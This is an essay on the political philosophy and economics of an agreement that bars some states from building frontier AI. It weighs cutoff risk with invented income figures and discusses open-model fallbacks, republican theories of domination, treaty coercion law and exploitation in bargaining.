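Suppose q is the chance that the state in the example loses access for a given year. With access its income is 113, and without it 90, so on average it gets

(1 − q) × 113 + q × 90 = 113 − 23q.

Building would have given it 110. The agreement is worse on average if 113 − 23q is less than 110, so if q is greater than 3/23, or about 13% (a little more than one year in eight). The threshold is low because the package beats building by only three points, while a cutoff takes away 23.

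All these figures are invented. The calculation assumes that a cutoff lasts exactly one year and affects every advanced model, that the risk is the same every year, and that income recovers fully as soon as access returns. It leaves out hold-up, in which the supplier uses the threat of a cutoff to worsen the terms. It also assumes that the state cares only about its average income, and that a state free to build would get 110 whatever suppliers did. The break-even point depends heavily on some of these assumptions and hardly at all on others.

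| Change to the example | Chance of a cutoff at which the agreement stops being better |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Each cutoff also costs five points in the following year | 11% |
| Extra income is worth less to a state the richer it is | 12% |
| A fallback system keeps income at 100 during a cutoff | 23% |
| A state that tries to build and fails is exposed to cutoffs too | 32% |
| A fallback system keeps income at 105 during a cutoff | 38% |

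The third row relies on the same assumption as the earlier comparison between investors and poor households, but the assumption barely matters here because a drop from 113 to 90 is too small to make a dollar much more valuable. It would matter more if the loss fell mainly on a few people, such as patients whose hospital stopped working.

The figure of 32% needs more explanation. The 110 for building combines a one-in-four chance of reaching 116 with a three-in-four chance of buying on the market and reaching 108. But a state that buys on the market can lose access as well. If a cutoff would bring it down to 90 too, and is just as likely with or without the agreement, then refusing the agreement gives the state

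0.25 × 116 + 0.75 × (108 − 18q) = 110 − 13.5q.

This equals 113 − 23q when q is 3/9.5, or about 32%. The simpler calculation exaggerates the danger of signing because it compares a risky agreement with a risk-free alternative.

The risk of a cutoff gives Paraguay almost no reason to refuse the agreement, because it already depends on foreign suppliers and would almost certainly buy access even if it didn't sign. Its income would average 108 − 18q without the agreement and 113 − 23q with it, so signing is better for any q below 100%. Paraguay would have reason to refuse only if signing made a cutoff much more likely or more damaging, for example by driving out competing suppliers. The risk is a much more serious objection for France, which has a real chance of building its own AI.

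Cutoffs can be shorter than a year. If the loss is proportional to time, the break-even point is 3/23 of a year, or about 48 days. An interruption as long as June's, but affecting every advanced model, would reduce the example state's income that year by about 1.1 points. Even if this happened every year, the state would average 111.9, which is more than it would get by building. On these figures, the June 2026 interruption is no reason to refuse the agreement. But the loss may not be proportional to time. An office can catch up on a week's postponed work, but a hospital has to treat emergencies immediately, and an army that lost its systems on the first day of a war might never recover.

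Nobody knows the real value of q, and one episode is not enough to estimate it. It probably varies from year to year, because a government is most tempted to cut off another during a quarrel or a war. That is also when the other needs AI most for its defence, so cutoffs would tend to be most likely when they would do the most harm. Even a long record without cutoffs would not be fully reassuring, since the dependent states might have given way whenever the supplier asked. If the chance is 5% a year, well below any of the break-even points, the chance of at least one cutoff in twenty years is 64%. A state could reasonably sign an agreement with that risk, but it would be foolish not to prepare for a cutoff. The risk is not unique to AI, as suppliers have also interrupted deliveries of nuclear fuel and vaccines.

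### Other suppliers

A state can prepare by having more than one supplier. In June, customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to OpenAI or Google the same day. Having several suppliers protects a state well if one company fails or raises its prices, but much less if the American government restricts access, because it has authority over all three companies. In the same month, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request.

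A Chinese supplier would give a state real protection against a cutoff by Washington but expose it to one by Beijing, which has its own export controls. A country that divided its important systems between American and Chinese models could probably survive a cutoff by either government, if it was willing to pay for both and the two governments did not make it choose. The United Arab Emirates found that a close partnership with one government limited its dealings with the other.

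An agreement that banned building would make this worse if its members acted together. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a state that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the members at once. Having three suppliers would not help if all three belonged to the agreement. Collective exclusion may be a fair penalty for a state that secretly builds a dangerous system. But the project would judge whether a state had done so, and a state wrongly accused would have no other supplier to turn to.

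### Models that nobody can switch off

An open model protects against a cutoff because once a state has a copy on its own machines, no foreign government can withdraw it. CEPA, an American think tank, published an opinion piece arguing that the June order would drive European and Asian customers towards Chinese open models for this reason.

How well open models substitute for a lost service depends on the task. By the end of June, Chinese companies were releasing open models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Opus 4.8 was one of the models Anthropic's customers could fall back on during the cutoff. A state running a good open model on its own machines could therefore have managed roughly as well as those customers did, even if it had lost every American service.

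The gap is wider in hacking, which matters for a state's own defence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the British and American evaluation, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 24% for the best earlier open model. But it never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 attempts, while the best closed models managed it in about 20. It got all the way through a simulated company network once in ten tries, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got those results. Much everyday defensive work, such as sorting through security logs and reviewing code, does not need the best model.

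Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would pay between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars for domestic machines that could run an open model for its government and critical infrastructure. Adapting a model to a national language would add less than ten million. Most middle-income countries could afford this, and it is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. If this fallback kept the state in the example at 105 during a cutoff instead of 90, the break-even chance would rise from 13% to 38%, though the cost of maintaining the fallback would lower that figure. The supplier would also have less leverage, because the state would give up at most eight points to keep its access instead of 23.

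But running a model is harder than downloading it. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, and just holding them would take eighteen Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Serving a whole government would take many more. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow no more than sixteen chips outside monitored facilities, so a state would have to keep its fallback system in a monitored one. That would be a problem if inspectors could switch the machines off, but it need not be if they only check that nobody is training a forbidden model.

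A state that runs an open model on rented chips depends on the data centre's owner instead of the model's developer. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on remote use of advanced American chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the purpose as stopping countries under export restrictions from getting round them by using data centres elsewhere. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and requires licences for five more countries. Most states can still rent chips, but the rule shows that a supplier can control the use of an open model through the hardware, at least where the user does not own that hardware.

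The supply of new open models is not secure either. A downloaded copy doesn't get worse, but it falls further behind each time the leading developers release a better model. Chinese companies have no duty to keep publishing their weights, and the Chinese government could stop them. There were also reports in July that the United States was considering restrictions on access to Chinese open models. An association of 179 founders and companies objected, and so did a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, on the grounds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a state should keep its own copies of the weights, and the machines to run them, instead of counting on downloading the weights later.

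The harder problem is that open models conflict with the purpose of the ban. Anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards out of them, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the evaluation. If the building states forbid others to build because a frontier model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, they can hardly publish the weights of their own frontier models. They could publish a model a year or two old that they had come to regard as safe enough. A restricted state's fallback would then always be out of date. That might be adequate for its clinics and tax offices, but much less so for defending its power grid against an enemy with a newer model.

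## Is dependence a wrong even if access is never cut off?

Suppose a supplier never interrupts its service, overcharges or asks for a favour. On the figures used earlier, a restricted state would then have an income of 113 every year, three points more than it could expect if it were free to build. The state could still have a complaint under republicanism, a tradition of political philosophy named after the Roman republic and unrelated to the American party.

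### The kind master

Imagine a slave whose master is fond of him and never gives him an order. He runs a shop, marries the woman he chose and says what he thinks. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, he is about as free as his neighbours. The Romans thought he was not free, because having a master was subjection even if the master never interfered, as the philosopher Philip Pettit explains in geopolitique.eu's *What Is Republicanism?* (2024). A citizen was free because the law protected his important choices.

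In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that you dominate me in a choice if you have the power to interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not you ever do. You interfere if you remove one of my options, attach a penalty to it, deceive me about it or credibly threaten to do any of these things. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for talking politics but allows it at election time, so the worker can speak only because the employer permits it.

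Almost everyone has some power of this kind over someone, and Pettit does not think all of it makes people unfree. He is concerned with the basic liberties, which are choices that matter for living well and that everyone in a society can enjoy at once, such as where to live and whom to associate with. People need enough protection in these choices to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The protection need not be absolute, and some can come from social pressure rather than law.

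Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, finds several reasons in Pettit's work why a power matters even if nobody uses it. Domination reduces people's choices, and it makes them uncertain, so they try to please whoever has the power. It also lowers their standing. Someone who has to worry about displeasing a master cannot speak frankly, and others know this, so they do not take what that person says seriously. Pettit thinks this loss of standing is the worst of these harms. It is also the only one that clearly remains if the master is kind and the slave trusts him.

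Two restricted states could each have an income of 113 and never lose access. The first has a supplier that could stop the service tomorrow but is too decent to do so. The second has its own copy of the model, which the supplier cannot take back. On Pettit's view, only the second is free in this respect, because freedom has to be secure even if the supplier turns hostile.

A sceptic will say that dependence does not matter if the supplier is certain to behave decently. In practice this is never certain, since American presidents serve for four or eight years and an AI agreement might last for decades. But that reply only repeats the argument about risk. The republican also has to claim that relying on another government's goodwill is bad even if the goodwill never fails. This claim is convincing for the slave, whose master has power over everything he does. It is less obvious for a customer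 whose supplier controls one service, and its strength there depends on how much else the customer uses that service to do.

### From slaves to states

Pettit extended the ideal to relations between states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) and later work. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), he considers people who live under a benevolent colonial government. It protects them well from one another, but they are not free, because the government could withdraw that protection whenever it liked. Electing their own government would not be enough if an outside power could still decide which laws that government dared to pass. The citizens would then not fully control their state, and the outside power would have power over them through it. Pettit thinks the domination of a state is bad only because of what it does to the citizens.

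The outsider could be a state, a multinational company or an international agency, and it can interfere by withholding important help. Pettit judges whether a people is free by asking whether its representatives can speak frankly to those of other countries, without having to sound like supplicants. Enroth's *On the Uses of Republican Theory* quotes the historian Quentin Skinner's definition of a free state as one that acts on the will of its citizens and does not depend on anyone else's.

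Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni applied the same ideal to the world economy in *What Is a Free State?* (2016). As Ronzoni restates their view in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (2024), a country can be formally independent and hold regular elections while foreign investors, or companies that could move elsewhere, in effect make its most important decisions. They often don't need to make threats, because governments guess what they want and adjust. Leaving states alone is therefore not enough to make them free. According to Jubb's *Taking Back Control* (2023), Laborde and Ronzoni want an international order that protects states from domination through means such as regulation, redistribution and counter-power.

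### Thirty years without an interruption

Suppose Kenya agrees not to build its own AI, and for thirty years an American company supplies AI to its hospitals, schools and tax offices without interruption. The Kenyan parliament considers a new tax on foreign technology companies. Nobody in Washington objects, but the finance minister drops the tax because he fears the hospitals could lose their AI. A braver minister might have introduced it, and perhaps the supply would have continued. On the republican view, Kenya lacks freedom in both cases, because it can have the tax only if the company and the American government choose to tolerate it.

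The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* gives the example of Ukraine, whose army relies on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. Musk has said that the entire front line would collapse if he turned it off, and the United States has reportedly used this dependence as leverage in negotiations. The essay argues that power over AI likewise comes from the ability to cut off access. The American controls of June 2026 showed that a government has this power over AI models.

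Kenya would depend on foreign AI even if it refused the agreement, but the ban makes this dependence harder to escape.

The ban is itself a loss of freedom only if building AI is one of what Pettit calls sovereign liberties, the choices that every people can make at the same time. He excludes, for example, taking more than a fair share of the world's fish and contributing one-sidedly to climate change or antibiotic resistance. If building frontier AI is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, it is excluded too, and a ban that bound everyone would take away nothing that a free people is entitled to. But then the United States is not entitled to build either. A few states might still build on behalf of all, as a few laboratories keep samples of smallpox, but on this theory all states would have to control the terms.

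More generous benefits can increase the supplier's power. In the running example, the supplier can take away 23 points of income by cutting off access. If it improves the service until the state's income rises from 113 to 120, and nothing else changes, it can take away 30. The state is richer, but it also has more to lose by displeasing its supplier. This applies only to benefits the supplier can withdraw. A model the state has already downloaded, or money it has already banked, makes it richer without giving the supplier more power.

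### Does self-government require building?

A people can lose control of its own affairs even if nobody in particular dominates it. If every country cuts its taxes to attract companies, they may all end up with lower taxes than their citizens wanted, even though no country ordered another to cut them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Catching Capital* describes the philosopher Peter Dietsch's argument that such competition is bad mainly because it undermines the self-determination of states. Dietsch concludes that sovereignty, properly understood, requires states to cooperate on tax.

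Self-determination could also support a ban on building AI. If competition drives every government to develop AI faster than its citizens want, an agreement to hold back would give those citizens a choice they had lost.

It does require that a people be able to make some choices together. Gädeke mentions an orchestra that decides to play Mahler's fifth symphony and a state that decides to make health care free, which no musician or citizen could do alone. Starting a national AI programme and keeping AI out of primary schools are both choices of this kind, and a ban on building takes away only the first.

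Losing one such choice does not end self-government. Danes make few cars, but they decide how fast people may drive them, how much to tax them and where to build roads. Nobody thinks they govern themselves less than Germans do. In defining freedom of choice, Pettit also remarks that two ways of doing something may not be different options, such as commenting on politics by letter or by email for someone who does not care which. If Paraguayans want AI that speaks good Guaraní, building a model and adapting someone else's may be two ways of doing the same thing. They are different options only if Paraguayans also want to be a nation that builds AI.

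The comparison with cars fails in one respect, because a government can inspect a car and specify what it will allow on the road, while a developer settles much of what matters about an AI model during training. Under Pettit's test, citizens control their own government if they can put a decision that goes against them down to bad luck, rather than having reason to see a hostile or indifferent will behind it. A Kenyan farmer who loses a subsidy because parliament tightened the rules may just have had bad luck. The farmer has much more reason to complain if the loss came from a foreign company changing how its model assesses applications, and no Kenyan can change it back.

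Self-determination seems to require control over how a country uses AI, including the ability to alter or replace a model, more than the ability to build one. If the supplier refuses to give that control and no good open model exists, building may be the only way to get it. Even complete control at home would not protect Kenyans from a dangerous system in California. For that, they would need some say over what others build, perhaps through a vote.

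### Equal standing

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that equality is mainly about how people relate to one another, not about evening out their luck. On this view, giving people more does not make up for treating them as inferiors. A lord who doubles his servants' wages still treats them as inferiors if he expects them to stand when he comes in. Similarly, a state barred from building AI could receive a large dividend and still be treated as an inferior if the states that build it made all the decisions.

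The philosopher Niko Kolodny has a related account, which Pettit discusses, in which people can be inferior because someone has power over them, because others have more power over third parties, or because they get less respect for no good reason. Even if Kenya's supply were completely secure, the building states would still have more influence over the AI that everyone else used. Kolodny thinks inferiority also requires that the stronger use or welcome their power, or that the weaker submit to it. If a building state neither used nor welcomed its power, and other states refused to defer to it, it would not make them inferior in Kolodny's sense, though it would still dominate them in Pettit's.

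Some transfers can cure an inferior status. A servant who inherits enough money to leave is no longer a servant, and a state that receives the machines and training to run its own AI has less need to defer to anyone. Pettit also allows that free people may need resources as well as legal protection. But a dividend that a state receives only while it stays in the lower class is different, because the payment depends on the status it is meant to offset.

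### Everyone depends on someone

No state produces everything it needs. Japan imports most of its fuel, and few countries could make all their own medicines. If depending on others were enough to make a state dominated, every state would be dominated, and a restricted state would have no special complaint.

Republicans do not ask states to be self-sufficient, however. Pettit uses "independency" for freedom from another's will, because "independence" suggests not needing anything from anyone. Republicans object when one state can interfere with another at will, and a state cannot easily do so if interference would badly hurt it too. France and Germany depend heavily on each other's trade, and both governments know that cutting it off would hurt both countries.

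Dependence on AI can be much more one-sided. In a cutoff, the state in the running example would lose about a fifth of its income, while a supplier with a hundred customers of equal size would lose 1% of its sales. The supplier could still decide that its reputation mattered more than winning the quarrel, but it would be in a much safer position than the state.

Some restricted states could threaten their suppliers in return. If an agreement forbade Taiwan to build, it would need American models, but American developers would still need TSMC's chips. India has weaker leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that India is OpenAI's second-largest market and suggest that it might be able to demand AI on its own terms. Paraguay has no comparable leverage. The same access agreement could therefore leave Taiwan fairly free and Paraguay at its supplier's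 mercy.

Mutual dependence can be uncomfortable. Two people pointing guns at each other are both careful, but neither is free in any attractive sense. Still, mutual dependence discourages each side from acting on a whim, and ordinary trade does this without the threat of violence.

### Whose freedom is it?

States are not people, so worrying about their freedom or status may seem confused. Kolodny says only individual, natural persons can be inferior to one another, and that ranking a person below a collective body would be "a kind of category mistake".

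Gädeke's reply begins with a puzzle about voting. Suppose three ministers agree to buy a foreign AI system only if it is both safe and affordable. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but unsafe. A majority thinks it is safe and a majority thinks it is affordable, yet two of the three would vote against buying it. To be consistent, a government therefore has to form a view as a group, which may differ from what most of its members think.

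Gädeke follows Christian List and Pettit in concluding that a group can make its own decisions without having a mysterious mind separate from its members. Dominating the group means dominating its members in what they do together. For example, Kenyans might each be able to plan their own lives but be unable, as a people, to plan a health service without worrying about what a foreign supplier will allow.

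This answer works well for domination, but it helps the argument about equal standing less. A Kenyan trade negotiator may well have to behave like an inferior, while a nurse in Nairobi may never deal with the supplier. The nurse can still resent being a citizen of a second-class state, but that injury is much less direct than a household servant's.

It is harder to say whether a government that does not speak for its people, such as a dictatorship, should be able to complain of domination. According to Gädeke, Pettit thinks that every people has a claim against outside domination, but only states that represent their people should enjoy full protection. He says that protecting an oppressive state could amount to licensing "wholesale mayhem or murder". Most people will be glad if a supplier can switch off the system a secret police force uses to track dissidents.

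Gädeke answers that even an oppressed people keeps the power to overthrow its government and set up a better one, and that outside domination weakens this power. She imagines guerrillas who overthrow the dictator of a small country and then find that they can do nothing a powerful neighbour dislikes. A democratic government that replaced a dictator in a restricted state would likewise inherit the ban and the supplier's power over its hospitals.

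She also doubts that good effects inside an oppressive state could justify dominating it. The dominating state would usually judge those effects itself, and it would still have its power after doing some good. But Gädeke allows that particular acts of interference may be justified under common institutions that keep them in check. For example, an agreement could let an independent court order a supplier to withdraw surveillance tools from a government that used them against dissidents. The supplier would not need unchecked power over everything else the country ran on AI.

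### Would refusal be worse?

A state that refuses the agreement may be more dominated than one that signs. If Kenya refused, it would probably still buy AI from the same companies, but with no treaty to appeal to. If the agreement guaranteed Kenya's supply and an independent court could enforce the guarantee, signing would reduce those companies' arbitrary power over it.

Republicans should accept this. Ronzoni thinks that interdependent states need joint rules and institutions to stay free, and Pettit distinguishes limits that a state endorses, such as those in a treaty, from limits that others impose on it. But an agreement reduces domination only if it restrains the supplier. Forethought's draft treaty lets the project judge who is in good standing, so a state might exchange several suppliers, each with some power over it, for a single body with much more power.

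Jubb warns that even institutions meant to protect weak states require members to give up some democratic authority, and that the strongest members may use these institutions for their own ends, as the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck argues has happened in the eurozone.

An improvement does not show that the remaining domination is acceptable. A slave sold by a cruel master to a kind one is better off but still a slave. Kenya's government may be right to sign if the alternative is worse, but the building states would still need to justify keeping a power over Kenya that they could give up without making anyone less safe.

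### Digital colonialism

Critics use the term "digital colonialism" when foreign technology companies take data and cheap labour from poorer countries and sell those countries services they come to depend on. Part of the complaint is that people were paid too little for what they contributed, which money could in principle fix. The rest is about power, for which Pettit's benevolent colonial government is the better comparison. A larger dividend would not make a restricted state free, just as better schools would not have freed the colonised.

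Wiaterek and Snoeij make both complaints without using the term. They say that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that talk of "benefits" appears to deny the extractive roots of the profits. They expect AI benefit-sharing to become another form of rivalry between the United States and China, like foreign aid, and to leave power even more concentrated. Their argument is mostly about consequences. They fear that poorer countries will get too little and have too little influence, but they do not discuss whether dependence would be wrong if the supply were generous and reliable.

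The Cairo Review's essay, which is about American export controls rather than a treaty, draws more directly on philosophy. It takes from Aaron James the idea that trade should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part, and from Charles Beitz the idea that countries whose economies depend on one another should share essential resources fairly. It compares AI with energy and water. A large enough benefit package might satisfy both demands. The essay also draws on Laura Valentini, who holds that coercive economic structures may fail to respect the people who live under them. If building states impose a ban that they cannot justify to those people, compensating them does not make the ban justified.

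The essay says that security can justify some controls, but calls on powerful states to limit them to truly strategic technologies. It also recommends that countries in the Middle East and North Africa pool their resources in shared research centres. If building AI above a certain limit were banned, these centres would be allowed only if their work stayed below it.

Calling this dependence "colonialism" can be an exaggeration. Colonial governments ruled by force, whereas a ministry that buys AI from a foreign company can usually stop buying it. The comparison becomes more accurate if the ministry can no longer work without the product, its country is forbidden to build a replacement, and the government enforcing that ban can also cut off the supply.

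## Would a state's agreement make the exchange fair?

Colonial governments seldom asked the people they ruled for permission, but a restricted state might sign the treaty that forbids it to build AI. Its signature seems to answer many of the objections to the exchange, though how much it proves depends on what would have happened if the state had refused. If Kenya's government has studied the terms and prefers them to the alternative, for example, outsiders who call them unfair appear to be claiming that they know Kenya's interests better than Kenyans do.

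### A ship at the Kiel Canal

States often limit their own freedom by treaty, for example by promising not to raise certain tariffs or test nuclear weapons. The classic legal defence of this practice comes from a dispute about a ship. In March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, an English steamer chartered by a French company, arrived at the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. The canal's director turned the ship away because Poland and Russia had not yet made a final peace and Germany was neutral. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of every country at peace with it, but Germany argued that it could not renounce its rights as a neutral in advance because they were an essential part of its sovereignty.

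The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument in *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). A promise to act or not to act restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but the Court held that the power to make such promises is itself "an attribute of State sovereignty". It cited restrictions that governments had meant to be permanent, such as those in the 1903 treaty in which Panama granted the United States control of the canal zone. It also accepted that a clause limiting sovereignty should be read narrowly when its meaning is in doubt, but not in a way that contradicts its plain words.

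By this reasoning, a state that agrees not to build frontier AI is exercising its sovereignty, not losing it. Anyone who thinks no state could validly make such a promise has to explain why it differs from a promise about a canal.

The Court's examples are much less reassuring about fairness. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war, and the Allies had threatened to resume fighting if it refused. A French engineer, Philippe Bunau-Varilla, signed the canal treaty for Panama two weeks after the country became independent. Panamanians resented the terms for decades, and the grant, which was supposed to be perpetual, ended in 1999. The judgment establishes that a state can bind itself, even permanently, but the Court did not consider whether the terms were just.

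### Bombs and boycotts

International law now voids a treaty if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980). A state can also disown a treaty if another party deceived it or bribed its negotiator, and a signature has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the negotiator personally. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which the Convention is based, mention the Czechoslovak president Emil Hácha. In 1939 German officials used something like third-degree methods to make him sign a treaty that turned Bohemia and Moravia into a German protectorate.

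The Convention does not mention economic pressure. Some members of the Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wanted the rule to cover "a threat to strangle the economy of a country". The Commission limited the rule to force in the Charter's sense and left its exact scope to later practice. Many lawyers from poorer countries disagreed. According to AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that advises on international law, most members of its sub-committee on the draft wanted to add "economic or political pressure", though the Japanese member preferred the existing text.

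The conference that adopted the Convention compromised by issuing a declaration that condemned the use of military, political or economic pressure to make a state conclude a treaty (United Nations, 1969). But the declaration is part of the conference's final act, not the Convention, so it does not make any treaty void. In a later declaration, on friendly relations between states, the United Nations recalled the duty of states to refrain from economic coercion aimed at another state's political independence.

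An AI agreement would therefore be void if the building states had obtained it by threatening to bomb other countries' data centres. Forethought suggests that some countries might threaten strikes on American data centres, or even war, to stop the United States from developing AGI alone. If the United States opened its project to others because of such a threat, that agreement would be void too. But if the building states had obtained an agreement by threatening to stop selling chips, it would probably be valid.

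The rule is narrow for a practical reason. Most treaties involve some economic pressure, and if pressure alone made them void, governments could escape almost any promise they regretted. The Commission knew that some jurists feared such evasion, and thought that limiting coercion to unlawful force would keep the risk small. But lawyers kept the rule narrow to prevent evasion, so we cannot use it to judge whether an agreement is fair.

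### An offer or a threat?

Philosophers usually say that threats coerce people and offers do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on coercion compares a robber with a travel salesman. A passer-by who refuses to hand over her money gets hurt, which leaves her worse off than if she had never met the robber, while a customer who refuses to pay for a holiday just doesn't get one and is no worse off than before. Some proposals, known as "throffers", combine a reward for accepting with a penalty for refusing. They count as threats, because whoever refuses is worse off than normal.

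Forethought's draft treaty contains a throffer, a combined offer and threat, because it rewards a country for staying below the limit on training runs and takes away even its existing AI-related trade if it does not. A country can be in this position without signing anything. Removing its good standing would take two-thirds of the votes, and the nine founding members could do this alone because they would hold 67% of the equity on which votes depend. By contrast, a building state would be making an ordinary offer if it gave Kenya half-price access in return for signing and otherwise kept charging the normal price.

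What normally happens is sometimes the wrong standard for judging whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. Compared with an ordinary day this is an offer, but the slave plainly acts under a threat, because nobody should be beating him at all. When the usual course of events differs from the morally proper one, Nozick would judge the proposal against whichever the recipient prefers.

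Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion*, still the standard work, relies on the moral comparison throughout. In his view, people are coerced if someone threatens to make them worse off than they ought to be, typically by violating their rights, and leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in. The United States would violate Kenya's rights by ending AI sales only if Kenya had a right to buy AI or to share in its benefits. States generally have no duty to trade with one another beyond what they have promised. Excluding Kenya from all AI-related trade would go further, though, because it would also stop Kenya from buying the chips to build its own AI.

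David Zimmerman's island example comes close to this. An employer offers a destitute woman on an island a job at a wage that barely keeps her alive. If the employer is merely the only one there, the offer may be mean but isn't coercive. But if she is destitute only because the employer stops her from building a boat, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because it should be compared with what she could get without that interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that this may be a dispute about words, since she is coerced by being kept on the island, not by the job offer. That seems right, and it means the employer still has to justify stopping her from building the boat, however good the offer is.

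Supporters of a ban on building AI believe the danger justifies it. If the woman had a deadly infection, the employer might be right to keep her from the mainland, and if frontier AI is dangerous enough, other states may be right to prevent Kenya from building it. But in that case Kenya's agreement adds little, just as the law against drunk driving does not depend on drunk drivers' consent. Agreement matters most when the danger does not clearly justify restricting a particular state, and in those cases a threat of exclusion makes agreement poor evidence that the exchange is fair.

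A threat may also be wrong even when one is free to carry it out. Mitchell Berman holds that a threat is wrong if carrying it out would be wrong, which would let states that build AI threaten any lawful refusal to trade. Blackmail is a hard case for this view. I may be free to reveal that my neighbour is having an affair, but not to demand $10,000 for keeping quiet. Similarly, the United States might be free to refuse to sell Kenya any AI, but still act wrongly if it threatened to refuse in order to extract a promise.

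Fairness depends largely on whether what is withheld is related to the promise. Refusing to sell chips to a state that would use them for a forbidden training run would help prevent that run, while withdrawing a hospital's diagnostic system would only hurt the state until it gave in. Belfield's proposal, which would withhold only large quantities of state-of-the-art chips, is much easier to defend on this point than an end to all AI-related trade.

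Joan McGregor thinks that comparison with a baseline overlooks power. In her account, a stronger party in a market can coerce a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, has no alternative, and may or may not suffer serious harm depending on what the stronger party does. The stronger party coerces the weaker one if it takes advantage of that position. While the United States and China compete, most states have an alternative for at least some purposes. If the two ran a ban together, many states would be in the weaker party's position even before anyone had threatened them.

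### A bargain that helps both sides

One party to an agreement can take unfair advantage of the other without making threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both sides gain, since the seller values the money more than the water and the hiker would rather lose the money than die. Wertheimer explains that the hiker is better off than she would have been with no sale, but worse off than with a fair one. The seller has taken part of the gain that should have gone to the hiker.

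Wertheimer measures fairness by the price the parties would reach in a competitive market, where neither could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke similarly thought that if anchors normally sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000. Wertheimer claims only that the competitive price does not exploit anyone. It might still be unjust for other reasons, such as that the buyer should not have been so poor.

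This standard works fairly well for the price of AI access. A supplier would be exploiting Kenyan clinics if it charged them three times what it charged similar customers who could easily go elsewhere, and its costs were the same for both. The promise not to build is much harder to price. There is no market for such promises, and states could hardly compete to supply them, because a ban that has to cover both India and France needs a promise from each. Each state could therefore hold out for a large part of what the whole ban was worth.

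Another possibility is to divide the gain equally. In the invented example, a restricted state would have an income of 110 if it were free to build. Suppose its agreement creates a joint gain of 20, including greater safety and more sales for the builders. An equal split would bring the state to 120. A package that brings it to 113 gives it 3 of these points and leaves the builders 17. This compensates the state for the lost freedom but gives it only 15% of the gain, so a state can be fully compensated and still be exploited.

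However, equal division gives odd results in other cases. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets over 99% of the gain from buying the water, so by this standard she is exploiting the seller. Building states could make a similar point about safety. A ban that prevents a catastrophe saves Kenyans as well as Americans, and the income figure of 113 doesn't include this benefit. If Kenyans' lives are counted at anything like their value to Kenyans, Kenya may already receive most of the gain. Equal division would then imply that Kenya owes the builders money, which few people would accept.

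Nozick's principle gives a different reason to doubt that the state should get half. Someone who gives up a dangerous activity may claim compensation for what they lose, but not a share of what their neighbours gain in safety. Only the commercial part of the builders' gain could then be divided. If 14 of the 20 points were safety and 6 were extra sales, half of those 6 would bring the state from 110 to exactly 113. If all 20 were extra sales, it should get 120. The same package could therefore be fair or exploitative depending on why the ban benefits the builders, and nobody has estimated how much of the benefit is safety.

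Defenders of hard bargaining ask how a deal that helps both sides can be worse than no deal if the stronger side had no obligation to deal. This objection is serious when the stronger side is a company that could decline to do business in Kenya, but weaker when it is a state enforcing a ban, because the state is not offering to leave Kenya alone.

### What a threat does to an equal split

Dividing the gain equally also takes for granted what each side would have had without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers would choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. If two bargainers have 100 units to divide, each unit is worth the same to both, and one of them gets x, the product x(100 − x) is greatest when x is 50, so they split the units equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a traveller who sells her phone because a thief has burgled her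 hotel room. With time she might get up to $1,000 for it, but she needs cash now and will accept $100. The only buyer will pay up to $200. They settle on $150, which divides the gain equally but is still a poor price for the phone.

In the AI example, the builders can deliberately lower the other party's fallback, as the thief did by accident. Suppose they announce that a state refusing the agreement will lose all AI-related trade. Without an agreement, the state could then neither buy models nor get the chips to build its own, so its fallback would drop from 110 to 100. An agreement would produce the same total as before, but more of it would appear to be a gain.

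| | No threat | Threat of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| State's income if it refuses | 110 | 100 |
| Joint gain from agreement | 20 | 30 |
| State's income after an equal split | 120 | 115 |
| Share of the joint gain in a package of 113 | 15% | 43% |

If d is the state's fallback, an equal split gives it

d + (130 − d)/2 = 65 + d/2,

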